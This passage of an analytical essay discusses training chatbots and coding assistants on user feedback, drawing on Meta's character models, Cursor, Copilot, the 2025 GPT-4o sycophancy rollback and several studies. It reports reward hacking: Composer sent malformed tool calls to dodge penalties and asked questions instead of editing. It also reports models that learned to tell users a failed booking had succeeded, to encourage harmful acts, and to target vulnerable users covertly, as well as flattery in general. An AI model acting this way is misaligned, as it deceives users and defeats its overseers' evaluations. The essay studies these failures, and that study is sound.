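| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight releases as successes, which is slightly generous because version 8's results are compatible with no change. Six releases show a clear gain on at least one measure, and four of them show one on both. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta estimates that this raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that release's gain. In version 10, the main cause was pictures that the character offered unprompted.

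Still, training on the annotators' choices evidently changed the model in ways users wanted, even though the annotators' preferences were slight and hard to predict. Before the launch, they preferred each new version to the last in only 50% to 53% of comparisons. A reward model trained on their choices up to September 2024 predicted those in the next three batches with 56% to 58% accuracy, and did barely better than chance when the annotators had held the conversations themselves. Accuracy recovered on each batch once Meta added that batch to the training data. A developer who collected preferences once and reused them for a year would probably have had much less success.

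In an experiment that isolates the effect of the prompts, Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with its latest version and once on conversations with older versions. The newer conversations raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, as much as some whole releases did. Some of the apparent difference between annotators and users may therefore come from the age of the conversations.

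Measuring engagement could not show every way the training made the model worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for Meta's standard Llama model of the same size. By version 14, the mathematics score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the programming score had fallen further to 55.8%. People who chat with a fictional character may not care about these losses, but they would make the same training a poor choice for a general assistant.

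### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

From version 8 to version 11, the win rate on user traffic and the gain in breadth rose together with each release, so in October 2024 the reward model would have looked like a good guide to users' behaviour. Version 12 had the highest win rate, 70.7%, but breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. That fall is only just larger than its margin of error, but compared with the previous release's 18% gain, it was plainly a failure. The correlation between win rate and breadth is 0.50 across all eight releases and 0.85 if version 12 is excluded.

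Meta's explanation is that training pushed the model into replies that the reward model had little basis for judging. An earlier warning came from the win rate on internal traffic, where a second reward model gave the new version only 43.7% against the old. Both reward models were based on annotators' choices, so the disagreement was between two sets of conversations, not between annotators and users. The second reward model was a useful check because it did not share all the weaknesses that training had exploited in the first.

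Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and that any large gap between the two kinds of traffic should be treated as a warning sign. *CharacterFlywheel* states that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but its table lists a 68.1% win rate on user traffic for version 14, which also had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11, at 66.5%, would also have exceeded the 65% limit.

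The gap between the two win rates separates the releases better, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others. But a rule fitted to a single failure is a guess, and another product would need to find its own threshold. It seems sound in general to build a second reward model from different conversations, keep it out of training, and stop when the two models' scores diverge.

### Four biases in users' reactions

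The same team also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart or thumb, or write a comment. In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Yet Meta concluded that four biases made all such models unsuitable as direct training targets.

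Training on user reactions causes several problems. Feedback is delayed, which makes clarifying questions look bad. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up when they are saying thank you and good night, so the model learns to score flattery and farewells highly. *CharacterFlywheel* likens this weakness to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict reactions from the topic alone, whatever the quality of the reply. A user who was already happy may like the next reply whatever it contains, so the model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

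The goodbyes in the heart study look like a result of the ending bias. Biases from topic and mood should do less damage when training compares several replies to the same message, because those replies share the same topic and history. This doesn't reduce biases from endings and delays, because one reply can say goodbye while another asks a question.

After version 12, Meta used the models that predict whether users will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as additional scores when choosing example replies to train on. Meta cites that version's failure as one reason, which suggests that version 12 relied on user signals more directly, though the published account doesn't say so.

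### Coding assistants

Programmers react to suggestions all day without leaving any feedback on purpose, because they have to accept or reject each one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the Cursor code editor trains on these decisions. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

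0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated model and gathers fresh reactions within about two hours, which keeps the feedback close to what the current model writes.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions, which may matter a good deal to a programmer. But a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become better at writing code.

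A code completion tool can easily raise its acceptance rate by offering fewer suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports live tests of a filter that hides unpromising suggestions. The acceptance rate rose, but suggestions made up a smaller share of the code that people wrote. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot, where focusing on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to count the characters that users accept and then keep. Favouring length caused another problem when an early model trained by reinforcement learning padded its code with unnecessary comments until GitHub penalised them.

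*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes an A/B test of Composer, Cursor's coding agent for longer tasks. Training on live reactions made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in dissatisfaction may have been due to speed.

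During training, Composer learned to exploit two loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent a malformed command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending one whenever it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed because the share of replies containing edits was falling steeply.

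Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked too few questions, while Cursor's Composer asked too many, probably because their rewards treated a lack of user response differently. Meta counted a reply without a heart as a negative, which discouraged questions. Cursor's reward for edits gave no penalty when there was no edit, so Composer could ask questions without losing reward. Before training on user signals, developers would benefit from checking what reward the model gets when the user does nothing.

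Cursor argues that hacking is harder to get away with when live users are involved than in a simulated test, because people who need working code will object. That is plausible for broken edits, which a programmer soon notices, but a pleasant farewell gives users no reason to complain.

In these cases users both supplied the feedback and judged the result. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on an automated judge's verdicts and tested it on live users. The new model was meant to replace two older ones. In a standard test, it completed gaps of several lines correctly 82.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the older editing model alone. When it replaced both older models in the live product, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds fell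 by 13%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the standard test left out the older model that specialised in completing code. Still, the same model looked clearly worse in the original editor but acceptable after changes such as not showing an ignored suggestion again. With those changes, dismissals were 10% lower than with the old pair, and the fall in retained code shrank to a statistically uncertain 3%. The drop in dismissals would not be statistically significant after correcting for the dozen measures tested.

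Gong and colleagues also checked whether their offline scores had predicted live results across 20 candidate models. None of the correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The most promising, between a simulated ratio of acceptances to rejections and live dismissals, was −0.71 for one group of candidates and −0.45 for the other. With at most ten candidates in each group, moderate relationships would be easy to miss, so this doesn't prove that the scores were useless. Meta's 0.95 came from the easier problem of predicting hearts with a model trained on hearts, whereas Copilot's tests mostly measured code quality and were used to predict what busy people would do with the code.

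### Were the users better off?

In the heart study, the researchers could see the gap's downside before release because they kept tracking the annotators' score. They found the goodbyes by reading replies and counting words, a check that neither score would have shown a need for. With the AI characters, the downside appeared only in the live test, as a week of slightly lower engagement and a wasted development cycle. Nobody knows how much more engaging the characters would have become if Meta had trained them on users' own choices, because it never built that version.

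The same behaviour would also score differently on hearts and on engagement. A model that says a warm goodbye too soon gets more hearts but fewer messages. The reverse might be true of a character that pleads with the user to stay. In either case, a developer could report an improvement by choosing the measure that rose.

The link between hearts and retention doesn't show which measure to trust. People who enjoy a chatbot probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, without the hearts causing them to return. Even if the link were causal, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the share of messages that received hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the ratio in the retention analysis also means hearts per message, that rise would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the heart-trained versions returned more often.

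Engagement has a different weakness, because people can spend more time on a product for good or bad reasons. Conversation depth rises whether someone sends more messages because they enjoy a character's company, because it keeps misunderstanding them, or because talking to it has begun to replace seeing friends. Code that a programmer keeps is somewhat better evidence of benefit, since the programmer had a task to finish and could have deleted it. But code with an unnoticed security flaw may also be kept, and it would still count as a success.

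## When users and expert testers disagree about an update, whom should a developer believe?

Meta noticed its chatbot's repeated goodbyes during testing, but OpenAI didn't catch a similar fault until after release. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Before the release, some of its own expert testers had reservations about the update, but users who tried it had seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users.

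### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of what outsiders know about the launch comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including ones to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

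Meta's heart reward may have caused harm in the same way. OpenAI adds that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. But it doesn't report how much weight the thumbs ratings received, or how the updated model would have behaved without them, so they are a likely but unproven cause.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Finally, experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles well spent time talking to it.

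OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of these testers explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy that might have explained their unease.

OpenAI launched the update because user signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the choice understandable. He estimates that a laboratory checks hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a gut feeling.

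The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers may notice things that an A/B test misses, but people who sign up to test unfinished software are probably not typical of ChatGPT's users.

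### Why did the trial users like it?

Users were on both sides of this dispute, since those in the trial liked the model but complaints followed its public release. One reason may be that OpenAI trained and tested the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so any taste users had for flattery would have raised its scores.

An average can also hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Flattery does little harm to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

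People probably also recognise flattery more easily when someone else receives it. A user may believe the model when it calls their business plan brilliant, while a stranger who sees the exchange on social media can judge the plan with more detachment. Some of the complaints may therefore have come from people judging other users' conversations.

OpenAI published no figures for the trial users' approval or for the complaints, so most users may still have preferred the new version when OpenAI withdrew it. The rollback was right if the model was giving people harmful encouragement, but it isn't evidence that most users had changed their minds.

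### The demand for GPT-4o's return

Four months later, the company and some of its users disagreed in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the new model as clearly better at coding, creative writing and other tasks, and the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people had lost a working routine and others a personality they had grown fond of. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4o would return; the restored version was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

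Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X that carried the protest hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

The proportion of posts involving emotion depends heavily on where one looks. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, classed 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as emotional attachment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large Reddit forum, found that 11% of posts in the week after the release objected to the loss of GPT-4o or of control over the choice of model. The share rises to 27% when it includes posts about frustration with a product version or missing conversations. Around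 30% of the complaining posts involved emotional use of ChatGPT.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts under the hashtag over eight months and sorted them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. The protest was therefore about more than companionship, although people who post under a campaign's hashtag may choose the reasons they expect to persuade others.

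Nobody measured how many users preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, about 700 million in August 2025, the number would be nearer 700,000.

Either figure probably understates the preference. After August only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of the default. Wu reports that from September OpenAI could also move sensitive conversations to a different model, whatever the user had selected. But the figure suggests that, six months later, few people cared enough to keep choosing the old model. Altman had also said that only "a very small percentage" of people were in "parasocial" relationships with a model, meaning one-sided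 emotional bonds.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

In a controlled experiment, researchers can vary how much a model agrees with people and keep the rest of the product the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own life.

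Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging from the margin of error, a randomly chosen user of the endorsing chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. A developer would normally welcome that result in an A/B test.

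The endorsing chatbot also left people more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the people it had endorsed admitted fault or apologised, compared with 75% of the rest. Participants called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

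The experiment compared two extremes. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have liked being endorsed or disliked being scolded. In the live study, nobody checked who was to blame for the real conflicts, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right.

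In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then choose one to continue with. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with a third under an even split. Most of them found that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

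In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of these versions over three weeks or used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and social satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes.

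More sycophancy does not always bring more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be objective, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no instructions. After automated tests, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The last two columns give the statistically adjusted difference from the objective version, in points on a five-point scale.

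| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the objective version lowest and the other three about equally, although the strongly sycophantic one abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. Users had little chance to notice this because they were discussing opinions, not facts. The objective version may also have seemed colder, and the effect of its tone can't be separated from the effect of its disagreement in this study.

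This makes the April trial slightly puzzling, since GPT-4o was already agreeable before the update. Perhaps the trial users liked other things about the new version, or perhaps they did reward the extra flattery, but too little to show up with about 50 people per version.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explored what might happen if a developer trained a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a small Llama 3 model and simulated the users with other language models.

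In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that this was fine.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. An A/B test would probably miss such a change. If 98% of users see no difference and split evenly, while the other 2% prefer the new model nine times out of ten, its win rate is

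0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% = 50.8%

so the developer would see a negligible improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change too. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' safety scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

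The simulation made targeting easy, because the vulnerable users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a product that remembers months of conversation may hold similar clues. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Their results show that training on approval can produce these behaviours, but they don't measure how often it does so in practice. The later cases with real users, which involved Meta's heart reactions and OpenAI's thumbs ratings, led to milder faults that people could see.

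### The case for believing users

Unlike users, testers have to guess what an answer is needed for, and GPT-5 is an example of what they can miss. According to Platformer, OpenAI assumed that almost everyone would be happy with a better model. It did not foresee how many people had built working habits around GPT-4o's style, which benchmark scores could not have shown.

Some users went further and claimed a right to decide. One user quoted by Lai wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." This claim doesn't depend on GPT-4o being the better model. A developer can meet it by offering both models, as OpenAI did for six months, without settling which group is right about quality. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described users as polarised, with strong feelings on both sides (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*). With opinion so divided, any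 single default would disappoint many people.

But users are authorities on their own needs, not on facts they can't see. The person with the imaginary plane ticket is satisfied only because the model misled them. One user's feedback also doesn't show what other users want. The 381 accounts in Lai's study were good evidence that those people had lost something valuable in the change to GPT-5, but very poor evidence of what hundreds of millions of others wanted.

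A user's approval also doesn't show how a response affects other people. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, this harms her too, but she can't rate the response.

### The case for believing experts

Testers can read many conversations, and some faults are visible only that way. When the strongly sycophantic model in Naveed and Fain's test was given each side's account of the same conflict, it cleared both parties 63% of the time. Each party would see only one supportive answer and have no reason to suspect a problem, but anyone who read both answers would notice it, even without special training.

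In April the testers' unease was a better guide than the A/B test. But they identified the wrong symptom, or at least a less serious one, and they were experts in designing models, not in psychology or medicine. Their job was to apply OpenAI's principles, which already discouraged sycophancy. They were therefore qualified to judge whether the model followed those principles, but not whether the principles suited its users.

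Expertise of this kind was also little help in the August dispute over GPT-5. As Wu notes, OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of the model's advantages over GPT-4o. Many protesters described the loss of a bond as the harm. The two sides largely agreed about what had changed but disagreed about whether it was good, and knowing how models work doesn't answer that question. Lambert suspects that people in leading laboratories also use the models quite differently from the average user, which would make their reactions a poor substitute for users' own.

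*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost ability. That may be true of some protesters, but it is a weak reason to dismiss them all. A writer whose routine stopped working had a practical complaint. Even a grieving user may be right that the new model is worse to talk to.

### Is it a question of time?

A third answer is that the real conflict is between what people like now and what they would approve of later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. On this view, expert testers are useful because they anticipate what users will come to think, so a developer who sides with them is partly choosing users' later judgment over their current one.

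In the booking example, the user approves today but is furious on reaching the airport, so a rating collected a week later would expose the fault.

Flattery fits this pattern less well. The public complaints about GPT-4o arrived within days, too soon for many people to have suffered long-term consequences. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. A developer who asked again after three weeks would have received the same misleading approval. Many of GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months, so they would count strongly in its favour on a simple measure of long-term satisfaction.

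People seem to need information more than they need time. Someone who has read the sister's account of the quarrel, or has seen the chatbot take her side as well, can judge its advice better than someone who has only used it for longer. Considered approval of this kind is harder to collect than a thumbs-up, but relying on it would be fairer to users than replacing their judgement with a tester's, because they might look at the evidence and still prefer the warmer model.

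### Which questions each group can settle

Developers should believe users over expert testers about whether an answer suited their purpose, the tone was pleasant or an update disrupted their work. But they need a representative sample of users, which neither thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nor social media hashtags provide.

On matters of fact, the developer should believe whoever can check. If the disagreement is about a booking, the developer may need to look at a computer log. If it is about behaviour that shows up only across many conversations, the developer needs people who can compare those conversations.

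Testers may suspect that months of use leave people worse off, and users may deny it, but finding out requires an experiment that follows people's lives as well as their ratings. The developer also has to decide how much comfort to give up for candour. It can leave much of that choice to adults when they bear the consequences themselves, but most people in the three-way test by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic version, so offering a choice will not eliminate sycophancy.

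OpenAI's actual problem in April was a vague warning from testers that conflicted with good numbers. The usefulness of such a warning depends on how often testers have one. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so 23% of their warnings would be correct. If a delay reliably exposes the fault, delaying after a warning is worthwhile when a faulty release would do more than about 4.4 times as much damage as a delay. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A developer that recorded every such reservation, including the mistaken ones, could do this calculation with real numbers.

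A delay is most useful if someone uses it to test for the problem that made the testers uneasy. In one test, Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on the same piece of work twice, once neutrally and once with the user saying "I really like" it. Among comparisons that had a winner, the default model was more positive when the user liked the work 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the objective version. OpenAI could have run a similar test on the old and new GPT-4o before launch and compared the results. A reassuring score would not have been conclusive, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate people often passed standard sycophancy tests. Testers would also have needed to talk to the updated model as a lonely, angry or very dependent user might, and read its replies.

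## Do automated judges notice the improvements users asked for?

Comparing thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often replace the selected rater with an automated judge. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong automated judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in an early study of general chat.

But an automated judge's preferences can differ from users' preferences, just as a contractor's can. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that judges may favour the first answer they see, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. Developers can reduce some of these biases by swapping the order of the answers or controlling for length. The judge must also infer what the user needed from the answer, which is a harder problem. If a user complains that a reply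 left out a step, the judge may prefer a revision that only tidies the layout to one that adds the step.

### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Many people who never press a feedback button still tell the model when a reply falls short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback that users wrote in their conversations, using two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to Arena, most of whom were testing models. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. The study looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback, in which users rephrase a request, correct an error, say that something is wrong without correcting it, or ask for missing information.

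Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found that 30 users gave feedback in their second message. Yet *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found feedback in only about 13% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. The two teams evidently used different criteria to separate feedback from ordinary follow-ups. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, although the user may have thought of it later.

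Both teams used language models to find the feedback, because a million conversations are too many for people to read. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations. Measured against the researchers' own labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it missed 64% of the feedback. GPT-4o did better for Shi and colleagues, agreeing with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

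Praise was a poor guide to quality. On Arena, it tended to follow worse and more toxic requests, apparently because some users were encouraging the model to do something it should have refused. Few complaints were about refusals, which made up less than 3% of replies.

### Is the feedback too noisy for training?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better reply. GPT-4o-mini answered each criticised request twice. For one version it saw only the request. For the other it also saw the original reply and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the replies, once with the complaint in view and once without it. These are its win rates for the Arena conversations:

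| Comparison | Complaint shown | Complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from scratch against the original | 81% | 86% |
| Feedback-based reply against the original | 89% | 61% |
| Feedback-based reply against reply from scratch | 48% | 19% |

Even when the reward model's input included the complaint, it did not score the reply that used the complaint higher than the one that didn't. However, the two replies also differed in a second way. The model writing the feedback-based reply was also given the old reply, which usually came from a much weaker model, and may have copied some of its faults.

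The researchers also finetuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replies of each kind, and GPT-4 scored the results on two public tests. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, training on feedback-based replies gave better results than training on replies from scratch in three of four comparisons and almost identical results in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, training on feedback-based replies gave worse results in all four. For example, with WildChat data, Mistral scored 31.8 when trained on feedback-based replies and 51.7 when trained on replies from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

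### A test with planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation was at fault. To show this, they needed answers with known errors. They took 500 difficult requests from Arena users, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, removing a condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts makes it delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, explaining how to fix it. Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92% were now wrong.

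A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. They first used a model to remove complaints about personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, because other users might not want the same change.

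| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's text gives the figures above, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%.)

Feedback helped the models fix errors even when it didn't include the correct answer. Telling the models only that their answer was wrong raised the small model's success rate by about 10 points and the large model's by about 3.

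### Which revision did the judge prefer?

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions directly, this time without seeing the complaint. For real complaints, it preferred the large model's feedback-based revision in 32.5% of cases and the other revision in 55.4%, and called the rest ties. If ties count as half a win, the feedback-based revisions had a win rate of 39%, even though they resolved 19 percentage points more of the complaints.

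These preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because when both revisions fix the error, the one made without feedback may be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where only the feedback-based revision had passed the check. For real complaints, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of such cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

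The researchers suspect that a model has trouble recognising a fix it could not have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini picked the corrected revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more and content less, which suggests that the judge favoured polished writing.

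An inability to detect the errors can't be the whole explanation. When the judge compared the original answers with the faulty ones, it preferred the originals 97% to 99% of the time. Even if all its failures were among the large model's 205 hardest planted errors, it would have detected more than three quarters of those errors. Yet it preferred the corrected revision in only 55% of those 205 cases. The judge can apparently detect an error when two answers are otherwise identical, but often overlooks it or gives it too little weight when they differ in many other ways.

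Polishing the feedback-based version first did not solve the problem. In a further test, the large model revised the faulty answer without feedback, then revised it again with or without the complaint. In 123 cases, only the revision with the complaint fixed the fault, and the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of them.

### How secure is the reply?

The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors, because the model that decided which revisions had fixed the problem agreed less with people on real complaints. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was high on planted errors, at 0.81, but only 0.24 on 63 examples of real complaints. Kappa can be low despite fairly high raw agreement if most verdicts are the same, so the low value doesn't mean the model was usually wrong. But some users said only that a reply was wrong, which gives a checker no way to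 tell whether a revision fixed it.

Suppose the check mislabelled half of the large model's 215 cases. If the judge chose the feedback-based revision in a third of the mislabelled cases, as it did across all real complaints, it was right in about 35% of the correctly labelled ones. If it rejected that revision in every mislabelled case, it was right in 68%. The judge missed many real fixes under both assumptions, but the 34% is a poor estimate of how often it recognised them.

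No human checked which revision was better overall. After a small trial, the researchers concluded that this was too hard for annotators because the answers were long and covered many subjects. Human raters might therefore make some of the judge's apparent mistakes too. The person who complained would probably find the comparison easier, because they know what to look for.

The argument also does not explain some of Liu and colleagues' results. In one test, their reward model was given the complaint and still rated the two kinds of reply about equally. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they only revised answers and did not train a model on the feedback. The drop on WildBench may therefore reflect a real loss of quality as well as the judge's failure to detect improvements that users asked for.

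### Telling the judge what the user wanted

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge what the user wants. Shi and colleagues tried this before the dispute began. GPT-4o found WildChat messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction, summarised what each user wanted (concise and direct answers, for example), and wrote a new reply to fit the summary. The researchers trained small models on this preference data. GPT-4o then judged those models' replies to other users' requests, using a summary of what each user wanted as a checklist.

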